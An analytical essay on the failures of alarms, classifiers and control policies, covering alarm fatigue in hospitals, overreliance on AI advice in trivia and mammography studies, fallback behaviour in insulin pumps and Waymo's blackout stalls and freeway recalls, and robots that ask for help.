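Axelsson describes anomaly detection as declaring anything unusual to be suspect and "worthy of further investigation". On that reading, an alarm only passes the case to a person, even if its label, such as "asystole", reads as a statement about the patient. A classifier with a reject option similarly passes a doubtful X-ray to a radiologist.

Suppose the alarms from the monitor with 1,000 windows count as abstentions. The monitor then has only one label, "normal", which it gives to 892 windows. It is right on 891 of them and wrong on the one missed event, so its coverage is 89.2% and its accuracy on the windows it labels is 99.9%. The 99 false alarms no longer count as errors, but a nurse still has to look at them.

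This reading fits many security systems. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes a security centre that has about 290,000 detection rules and treats about 9,000 of them as informational because they are wrong so often. Analysts use alerts from those rules only as supporting evidence or when they go looking for threats. Uetz and colleagues studied a method that extends this idea to all alerts, so that an analyst reviews a case only when its combined risk score is high enough. For example, a crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might each be harmless, but all three on one machine in one day could mean that someone is stealing data.

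An alarm can't always be read as a handover. A classifier abstains when it can't choose between labels, but a detector may sound because the evidence for an event is overwhelming. A handover also needs someone to receive it. Since 2020 the supercomputing centre has had a router that responds to some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the address involved, without anyone investigating first. A false alert then cuts off a legitimate user, just as a wrong decision would. An alarm that makes a nurse leave another patient also implies at least that the monitored patient needs attention now.

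An alarm can fail as a statement about the patient or as a handover to a nurse. When it reports a short burst of ventricular tachycardia that needs no treatment, the statement is correct but the handover is a poor use of the nurse's time. An alarm set off by toothbrushing is false as a statement, but somebody should still check the patient if six of the seven leads seem to show a lethal rhythm. A hospital judging its monitors therefore has to measure both how often the named event occurred and how often the visit was worth making. How nurses respond after many wasted visits is a separate question, and it affects how much harm a false alarm does.

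### What silence means

An anomaly detector usually gives no signal, and staff normally take this to mean that all is well. The lack of a signal is therefore an answer that can be wrong, whereas a text generator that gives no answer has abstained.

A detector's silence is nearly always correct, mainly because the events it is meant to detect are rare. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.998% of the records. In the 2021 sepsis study, 93.4% of all stays were free of sepsis, compared with 94.6% of stays without an alert, so doctors could learn little from the absence of an alert beyond what the base rate already showed. Yang and colleagues found that network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks they studied. In those cases, silence was wrong but could not be distinguished from ordinary silence.

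Nurses check a patient less often when a monitor is installed, so the monitor's silence carries meaning. Calling that silence a false claim would still go too far, because the detector has put out nothing that could be specific or invented.

The absence of an alert can also mean that the model has abstained. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because the scores vary too much. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases in the four health systems met the criteria for sepsis in that period. Unless the screen shows that a score is missing, a doctor can't distinguish a patient at low risk from one the model has not yet assessed. Alerts can also be absent because some hospitals mute them for several hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, early false alerts suppressed later alerts that came closer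 to the onset of sepsis.

### The detector's own "I don't know"

Heart monitors have technical alarms, which indicate a problem with the measurement rather than the state of the patient's heart. If an electrode comes loose, the screen shows "Lead Fail". If the ECG is noisy, it shows "Artifact", and if the noise continues, the monitor sounds a continuous foghorn tone and shows "Arrhythmia Suspend", which means it has stopped checking for abnormal rhythms. These alarms are the closest a monitor comes to abstaining, and they prevent a nurse from mistaking a loss of monitoring for a sign that the patient is well.

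Drew and colleagues counted 791,632 technical alarms, nearly a third of all alarms, although about four fifths were silent text messages. A monitor's suspension, unlike a chatbot's refusal, leaves a danger in place, because the patient's heart can stop while nothing is checking it. Somebody has to restore the signal quickly, and the alarm message does not always help. Drew and colleagues say few nurses know that "Lead I Fail" refers to the electrodes on both arms, and they recommend a message that names the electrode to check.

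These signals also detect only bad input, much as a filter in front of a classifier might reject a blurred X-ray, so they miss cases where the monitor misclassifies a clear input. Only 9.3% of the false heart alarms came with a signal too poor to analyse, and most of the checked alarms came with a good signal. A monitor that reported every loose wire and noisy trace would therefore still have sounded most of its false alarms.

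## Alarm fatigue and overreliance: how people respond to each failure

A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time, and it does more harm if it makes her slower to answer the next alarm, which may be real. A family doctor who has read many good discharge summaries may stop checking them and miss an invented drug. But people also trust alarm systems too much, and they can trust a wrong label that comes with no fluent text, so the evidence only partly supports the idea that people neglect alarms after false ones and trust errors when they are written fluently.

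### Fatigue, workload and sensible doubt

Alarm fatigue is a slower or missing response to alarms after many earlier ones needed no action. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also defines it by how fast and how often staff respond. Shah and Senapati define it as desensitisation, which is only one possible reason for a nurse to respond slowly.

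Workload is one reason people respond late to alarms. A nurse who is giving an injection when an alarm sounds will be late even if it is the first alarm of the week. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) separates overload from desensitisation in a study of electronic health record alerts. Overload comes from the amount and complexity of the work, including the effort of sorting useful alerts from useless ones. Desensitisation comes from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Attention also fades with time, so a technician who watches heart traces for hours will probably notice less at the end of the shift, even if no alarm has sounded.

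Doubting an unreliable alarm can also be the right decision. In the San Francisco study of heart alarms, most alarms for ventricular fibrillation were true, while nearly all those for one kind of slow rhythm were false. A nurse who responds faster to the first kind is using the monitor well, but she should still go to both, since a missed event can be far worse than a needless check. Her doubt becomes a problem when she responds less urgently than the alarm's accuracy and the danger to the patient justify. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that useless alerts caused no fatigue, because staff did not rely on them.

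Researchers cannot easily tell alarm fatigue from sensible doubt in interviews. Zhu and colleagues spoke to 27 intensive care nurses in southwest China. One said he dealt with urgent alarms at once but finished his current task before seeing to unimportant ones, which the researchers classed as a sign of a balanced workload. Another said she might not pay much attention to an alarm she thought was not serious, which they classed as a symptom of overload. The two nurses may have been describing the same habit. A third described something plainly dangerous. She had seen colleagues switch off blood pressure monitoring, after which the machine would not sound an alarm even if the pressure dropped to 20.

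### Confirmation times in three Swedish hospitals

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly staff responded to all 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments in October and November 2023. The two larger departments had an alarm every 30 seconds on average, and the rural one had one every two minutes. About 86% were technical alarms, such as those for a loose electrode.

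Staff have to confirm each alarm on a monitor. They took a median of 11 seconds for high-severity alarms, such as those for a stopped heart, and 132 seconds for low-severity ones, such as those for a fairly fast pulse. A quarter of the high-severity alarms took longer than 33 seconds, and a quarter of the low-severity ones took nearly 15 minutes or longer.

More alarms barely slowed the response to serious ones. The median response time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, and for every 4.8 extra alarms an hour for low-severity ones. Technical alarms alone rose from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. By these estimates, an increase of 250 alarms an hour would add about two seconds to the high-severity median and 52 seconds to the low-severity one. Staff apparently triaged the alarms, keeping up with the serious ones by letting the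 minor ones wait.

The result does not rule out alarm fatigue. It comes from comparing busy hours with quiet ones, which would not detect years of alarms slowing everyone equally at all hours. The hospitals also had more staff when they had more alarms, which could hide some of the slowing. The median is a poor measure of the slowest responses, which are the most likely to harm a patient. A confirmation shows only that someone pressed a button, and Johansson and colleagues could not tell true alarms from false ones or measure harm.

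They also interviewed 20 staff members. One nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf, while others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to the most serious ones. Almost everyone thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. This can cause delays even without alarm fatigue because, as a physician with ten years' experience pointed out, an alarm can keep beeping while each person thinks it is someone else's problem.

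### Deaths and questionnaires

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counted 98 alarm-related events that harmed patients between January 2009 and June 2012. Zhu and colleagues report that 80 of these patients died, 13 permanently lost some bodily function and 5 needed longer care, and that the true number of events may be up to ten times as high. According to Shah and Senapati, the US Food and Drug Administration counted 566 alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2010, more than four times as many deaths per year as the Joint Commission counted.

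These counts show that failures around alarms can kill, but not how often, because they leave out how many alarms sounded and how many patients alarms saved. "Alarm-related" is also broader than alarm fatigue. According to Shah and Senapati, human errors such as flat batteries, badly connected leads and poor communication account for about 47% of reported incidents with heart monitoring.

The deaths do not conflict with the Swedish response times either. The Swedish data included about 42,000 high-severity alarms over two months. If staff had failed to answer one in 10,000, about four patients would have been left without help, and the median response time would still have been 11 seconds.

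Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 70 nurses in Munich for *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*. The 59 who answered all nine core questions scored between 14% and 78% of the maximum. Their average was 49%, which the researchers call moderate to high fatigue. Nurses with more than a year in intensive care did not score significantly higher than newer ones, but the comparison included only six newer nurses, so it could have missed a large difference.

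The questionnaire covers both the effects of alarms on nurses, such as reduced concentration and headaches, and the ward's practices, such as updating instructions and adjusting alarm limits. A nurse on a badly organised ward can therefore score higher even if she responds to alarms just as quickly. Surveys are good evidence that alarms make the work harder, but they can't show that patients waited longer.

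The 2026 review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. Some staff switched alarms off, and some ignored them, including alarms that could have indicated a patient was getting worse.

### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists divide people's trust in an alarm system into compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance, the tendency to take no action while the system is silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) studied how each depends on the system's accuracy in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. In theory, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance only on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. These values are about 8% and 99.9% for the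 imaginary monitor that checks 1,000 time windows, so a nurse should doubt its alarms but trust it when it is silent.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while also watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. Each student completed 80 half-minute trials, and the gauge left its range in 40 of them. Three of the four groups had an automatic alert, which behaved differently in each group.

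| Group | Failures signalled | False alarms | Response time on signalled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | – | – | 0.91 s (equivalent trials) |
| Perfect alert | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Alert with false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 s |
| Alert with misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 s |

False alarms slowed the students' responses to real failures. They took about four times as long to respond as students with a perfect alert, and longer than students with no alert. But they still responded to 93% of the true alarms and rejected about two thirds of the false ones. They were evidently checking the gauge before they pressed the key, which was sensible when only 40 of 72 alerts were real.

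Misses reduced reliance on the alert but not compliance with it. Students whose alert often missed failures still responded at once when it sounded, because it never gave a false alarm. When it was silent, they watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures it missed.

False alarms reduced reliance too, which the theory does not predict. The alert with false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have safely ignored the gauge until the alert sounded. Yet even while their alert was silent, they tracked the target worse than the group with a perfect alert, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may damage trust in the whole system. Meyer and colleagues later found the same asymmetry in response times, though not in subjective ratings.

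Each group in this experiment had only eight students. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right. Nurses and doctors seldom have such clear information.

Other experiments found weaker effects of false alarms, or none. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that people watching moving road scenes ignored the warning sounds whether or not these were fairly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false alarm rates. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports that false alarms did little harm when people inspected products for faults, presumably because the standard for a good product was clear. Misses did more harm. In one experiment,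 when an aid that gave no explanation missed a fault, people also overlooked it 43.1% of the time.

### Wrong answers about films

With a text generator, the main worry is overreliance, which means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on overreliance with 3,132 people. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom mention, and the model got them wrong almost every time.

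In the first experiment, people could ask the model the questions directly, but about 10% of the requests failed, so the researchers used recorded answers in the later experiments. People chose whether to see the advice in the first four experiments, but it appeared automatically in the last. The table shows the share of questions on which people declined and the share they answered correctly. The researchers did not report accuracy for the first two experiments.

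| Experiment | Declined, no advice | Declined, with advice | Right, no advice | Right, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

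Advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses in every experiment. The largest drop, from 44% to 3%, came in experiment 1b. Across the unpaid groups for which the researchers report accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers that would have been correct. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants' confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

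Paid participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Those who could ask for advice did so less often than unpaid participants, on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in the second experiment, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the third. In all three experiments that offered payment, it improved the accuracy of people with advice. But it raised their rate of declining by at most about six percentage points, far too little to close the gap. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no sign of this.

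This payment is the exam penalty for a confidence level of 50%, so people should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a ready answer lowers the threshold at which people decide that they know enough. However, paid participants with advice had an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimate they were usually right to answer. Their rule for deciding may have been sound, but their confidence was far too high. Their results imply an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for paid participants without advice and nothing for declining every question.

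Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that trust in this advice cannot have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. The participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions on which the model would fail. When the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right, so someone used to such models had some reason to expect a good answer. The experiments show what happens when that expectation is wrong, but not whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree if the advice were usually right.

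### Wrong labels on mammograms

If fluent text caused this trust, a bare label should cause much less. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories from what they believed was an AI system. BI-RADS is the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

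When the AI suggested the right category for a mammogram, all groups of radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it suggested a wrong one, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The study had no readings without AI, so part of the difference may come from right suggestions raising accuracy rather than wrong ones lowering it.

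A second study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), had ten readers from the English breast screening programme examine 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they examined the same cases using a real software product that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also moved their eyes to new points slightly less often, which suggests that they searched less thoroughly when the software had not marked the cancer.

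On 14 cases without cancer that the software wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they used it. The researchers suggest that people may dismiss false marks, which would fit the idea that false alarms lead people to ignore alarms. But each mark came with a score from 0 to 100, and readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's mammogram on which the software marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. If the low scores reassured them, the improvement came from trusting the software. The study is small, and the software got nearly half of its cases wrong, far more than readers would see in practice.

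When the software flagged nothing, these mammogram readers relied on it far more than Dixon's students relied on an alert that missed most failures. The students knew about the misses and watched the gauge, but the readers could not know in advance which cancers the software would miss.

### Feedback and effort

The radiologists trusted wrong advice that gave them only a category, so such trust does not require fluent text. Fluency might still make the problem worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test it either, because they never compared a fluent answer with the same answer given as a single word.

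Two other differences may explain more of the contrast between how people respond to alarms and to answers. One is whether people discover the error. A nurse who responds to a false cardiac arrest alarm can see at once that the patient is alive, and after many of these she has good reason to doubt the monitor. A family doctor who reads a generated summary that lists a drug the patient never took may never find out that it is wrong. Each unnoticed error leaves the doctor's trust unchanged or raises it, because the summary looked fine.

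The other is effort. Ignoring an alarm saves work, and so does accepting an answer. Trusting a detector's silence also saves work, which may be why people did so in the mammogram and inspection studies. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that people tend to become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not prevent it. None of these experiments varied feedback and effort separately, so it is uncertain how much each matters relative to the other.

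If effort matters more than fluency, people will probably also ignore text that creates work for them. Doctors in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quickly dismissed alerts that the record system showed when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. People could dismiss a chatbot's warnings in the same way. If a chatbot adds "please check this" to every answer and 90% of the answers are right, the warning is needed one time in ten, about as often as the monitor's alarms are real, and it does not help the reader find the answer that needs checking.

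AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as editing files, may ask the user's permission before a risky step. If one request in 200 is harmful, a user who approves everything without reading is right 99.5% of the time and saves a lot of effort, much like a nurse who silences every alarm. But the user doesn't find out about the bad approval until the damage appears, so these requests combine the repetition of alarms with the hidden errors of a discharge summary.

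A high approval rate would not prove that users had stopped reading, because careful users would approve the same 199 harmless requests. To test whether they had, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and measure whether users catch fewer of them as the number of requests grows.

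## Control policies: systems that cannot decline to act

An AI agent that asks permission to delete a file can wait for the answer, and the file will still be there. A car on a freeway keeps moving while it waits. When the X-ray classifier abstains, the image stays the same until a radiologist looks at it, but a control policy's situation changes whatever the policy does:

next state = f(current state, action, outside events)

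Setting a control policy's action to zero doesn't stop the system's state from changing. A car that neither brakes nor accelerates keeps rolling, and a pump that delivers no insulin lets glucose rise. When its uncertainty is high, a policy can therefore only switch to a fallback action, such as slowing down, stopping, returning to a preset dose or calling a human. Any of these can do harm in the wrong situation.

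### A railway crossing and a lost glucose reading

Suppose a car is driving slowly along a street when its cameras pick up something ahead that has a 20% chance of being a solid object. Hitting a solid object carries a penalty of 10, and stopping carries a penalty of 0.5 for the delay. Driving on has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the car should stop.

Now suppose the car has the same view while it is on a railway crossing. If a train has a 1% chance of arriving before the car can move again, and being hit by it carries a loss of 10,000, stopping has an expected loss of 100. The car should creep forward, although it is as unsure as before. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions videos of driverless taxis stuck at railway crossings.

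In Chow's rule, the penalty for abstaining, d, depended on the clinic. For a moving car it can change from one second to the next, so no single confidence threshold is right everywhere. The car had a better option a few seconds earlier, which was to wait in front of the tracks until the far side was clear. A classifier can decide whether to abstain once it has the image, but a policy has to plan ahead so that a safe fallback is still available when it needs one.

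The insulin pump has the same problem, though it develops more slowly. Suppose the woman's glucose sensor fails while the pump is delivering 2.4 units an hour. If her glucose has started to fall, keeping that rate could push it dangerously low. Stopping insulin is usually safe for a short time, but a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without it. Returning to her preset rate of 0.8 units an hour is a reasonable compromise if the last reading was 11. If it was 4.6 and falling, even that rate may be too much and the pump should stop, though the insulin already under her skin will keep lowering her glucose. The pump can also alert a nurse to take a finger-prick reading, but this helps less the longer she takes to arrive.

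### Small errors and unfamiliar situations

Engineers often train control policies to imitate recordings of experts. Expert drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car about to leave it. If the policy steers slightly wrong, the car reaches a position that the recordings barely cover, where the policy is more likely to steer wrong again.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how errors can accumulate when a policy imitates an expert. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would also have met, and recovers at once from every error, it makes about εT errors in T steps. In the worst case it never recovers, so every step after the first error is also an error, and the expected total can grow in proportion to εT². With ε = 0.001, lengthening the task from 100 to 200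 steps doubles the expected errors from 0.1 to 0.2 if the policy always recovers at once, but nearly quadruples them, from 4.9 to 18.8, if it never recovers.

A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The policy drives, an expert records the right action for each situation the policy gets into, and the policy retrains on both the old and new examples. It then has examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

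Part of this argument applies to text generators, since a language model learns from text that people wrote and then has to continue text it wrote itself. But a false birth date in GPT-4o's biographies barely affected the later sentences, because little else depended on it. By contrast, a car's position always affects what happens next, so a steering error has consequences unless something corrects it.

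The car has one advantage over most text generators because it gets new information at every step. Its cameras show that it is drifting towards the kerb, but this helps only if the policy responds correctly. The pump's software can correct a wrong dose because its designers gave it a rule for both high and low readings. But a policy trained by imitation may steer into a kerb that its cameras show clearly, if no expert in the recordings ever came that close. A collision also can't be undone, whereas a writer can delete a false sentence before anyone reads it.

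### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running driverless taxis there. In a filing with the state's utilities regulator, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars' rule was to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for a reply. The worker gives advice but does not take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company set up these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed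 more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests came in so quickly that they caused a backlog.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, most cars get a reply almost at once. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another 15 minutes. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo has not published its own.)

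San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) was probably counting stoppages, not cars, when it wrote after a public hearing in March 2026 that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. There were 829 cars in the area, and Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that officials cited Waymo data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That would be about two stoppages per car.

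People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency workers moved at least two of them. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". That is consistent with the city's count of at least three, but delaying an ambulance can do more harm than delaying many passengers.

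The phone line meant for such emergencies was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At the hearing, Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the surge in requests from its cars, the same reason it gave for the failure of the cars' own fallback.

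Each car's decision to ask was reasonable by itself. If a reply normally comes within seconds, asking causes only a short delay, while driving into cross traffic could kill someone. But the delay depends on how many other cars are asking, and the blackout gave hundreds of them the same reason to ask at the same time. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem. The hospital could have the same problem if a new scanner made its classifier refer half of all X-rays to a single radiologist.

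Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the backlog, but the cars' design also deserves some blame. Waiting in a junction is a poor fallback if nobody answers, and the designers could have added a second fallback, such as crossing with extra care or parking at the kerb after a minute. Waymo later told its cars to pull over and park, and suspended the service. San Francisco's mayor says the company got its cars off the road after he phoned its chief executive.

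Engineers say that a driverless car that cannot continue should fall back to a "minimal risk condition". The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the main standard on driving automation should set a minimum requirement for what counts as one. Under that standard, a level 4 car handles its own fallback, while a level 3 car relies on a person ready to take over. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Smith also noticed that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so the remote workers may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. If the outage had also cut off wireless communication, no car could have received help.

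Waymo's main fix was to give its cars information about power outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". In effect, this lowers the confidence a car needs before it goes without asking. The change should shorten the queue for remote help, but it also removes a check, and Waymo has not published figures on how often remote workers' answers had prevented a mistake. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has for each car. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had too few workers or cars that asked too often. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how companies use remote help.

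### Cars in closed freeway lanes

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem and drove on where they should have stopped. Waymo described the incidents in recall reports published by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures intended to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles, finished updating their software by 29 June, and resumed freeway trips.

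The problem recurred in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the last three came after another software update. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, effective 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway trips in other states too. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo told Reuters that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and that it was still working on a remedy, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

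The reports only partly support reading these incidents as the driving equivalent of a confident wrong label. Two other Waymo recalls help distinguish this explanation from others, one over school buses (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)) and one over flooded roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

| Recall | What the cars did | Did the software detect the hazard? |
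|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Stopped or began to stop, then drove on too early | Apparently, since the cars responded to it |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Slowed down but did not stop | Yes, as a possible hazard |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Entered and drove at speed | No in Phoenix; unclear in the Bay Area |

In the flood case, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove into it at reduced speed. This was clearly not a confident error. Slowing down was a fallback action, but it was too weak for the situation. With the school buses, the cars used the right fallback but ended it too soon.

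The Phoenix incidents come closest to a confident error, because Waymo writes that the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. According to the report that NHTSA published, the Bay Area cars did not recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway. With the second fault, a car's software could have identified the lane as closed with high confidence and still have entered it to avoid something it ranked as worse. The "and/or" leaves open which fault occurred in each car, and Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank.

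None of the reports gives a confidence score, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how uncertain the software was. A passenger told reporters that the car "started freaking out" near the merging lanes, according to The Washington Times (2026), which may be a sign of uncertainty, although jerky driving can have other causes. The June update also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This suggests that the earlier software did not slow down enough when it detected a possible construction zone. If so, the cars could already register uncertainty but lacked a suitable fallback for it.

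The second November recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer until something briefly hid the officer from view. The software apparently treated the missing signal as permission to go, much as hospital staff may take a silent monitor to mean that the patient is well.

Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* criticises the company for continuing to operate after quick repairs for floods, school buses and construction zones, only to see more incidents each time. Koopman wrote it after the June recall, and the autumn incidents strengthen the case. One likely reason such repairs fail is that a map can keep cars away only from the construction zones somebody has marked on it. Taking every car off the freeway avoids that problem. This is also a form of abstention, but people at the company and the regulator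 had to decide on it because the cars had not stopped by themselves.

Waymo's cars may have had low confidence at dark junctions and high confidence near cones, and adjusting a single caution setting to fix one problem would have made the other worse. The blackout and the recalls therefore don't show that the cars were generally too cautious in December and not cautious enough by April.

### Robots that ask for help or detect their own failures

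*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for making robots ask for help only when they need it. A language model lists several possible next actions, plus "none of these", as a multiple-choice question and gives each option a probability. The robot discards the options whose probability is below a threshold. If one option is left, the robot acts, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

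In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal one 0.35. Both score above the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", that option might have scored 0.95 and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

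The researchers set the threshold with conformal prediction, which here guarantees an average success rate, such as 85%, on tasks of the same kind. The guarantee covers the robot's plan, not its movement. It assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the action it chooses, and that the person gives the right answer. It also assumes that a person is available to answer, which was not the case in San Francisco.

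A robot with a good plan can still drop the bowl, so other methods monitor the movement itself. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. It scores how unusual the robot's camera images and planned movements are, and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit that varies during the task. They tested it in simulation and on a real two-armed robot, with tasks such as folding a towel. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small network on both successful and failed runs. It uses the internal features of a model that turns images and written instructions into movements to predict whether the run will fail. They tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

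FAIL-Detect does not require failure data, which would be hard to justify collecting with cars on a freeway. Like the bedside monitor, though, it can flag an unusual movement that succeeds and miss a familiar-looking one that fails. SAFE's network learns to recognize failure, but it relies on the features of the policy it monitors. If those features contain little information about a row of cones, the network may miss a failure involving them.

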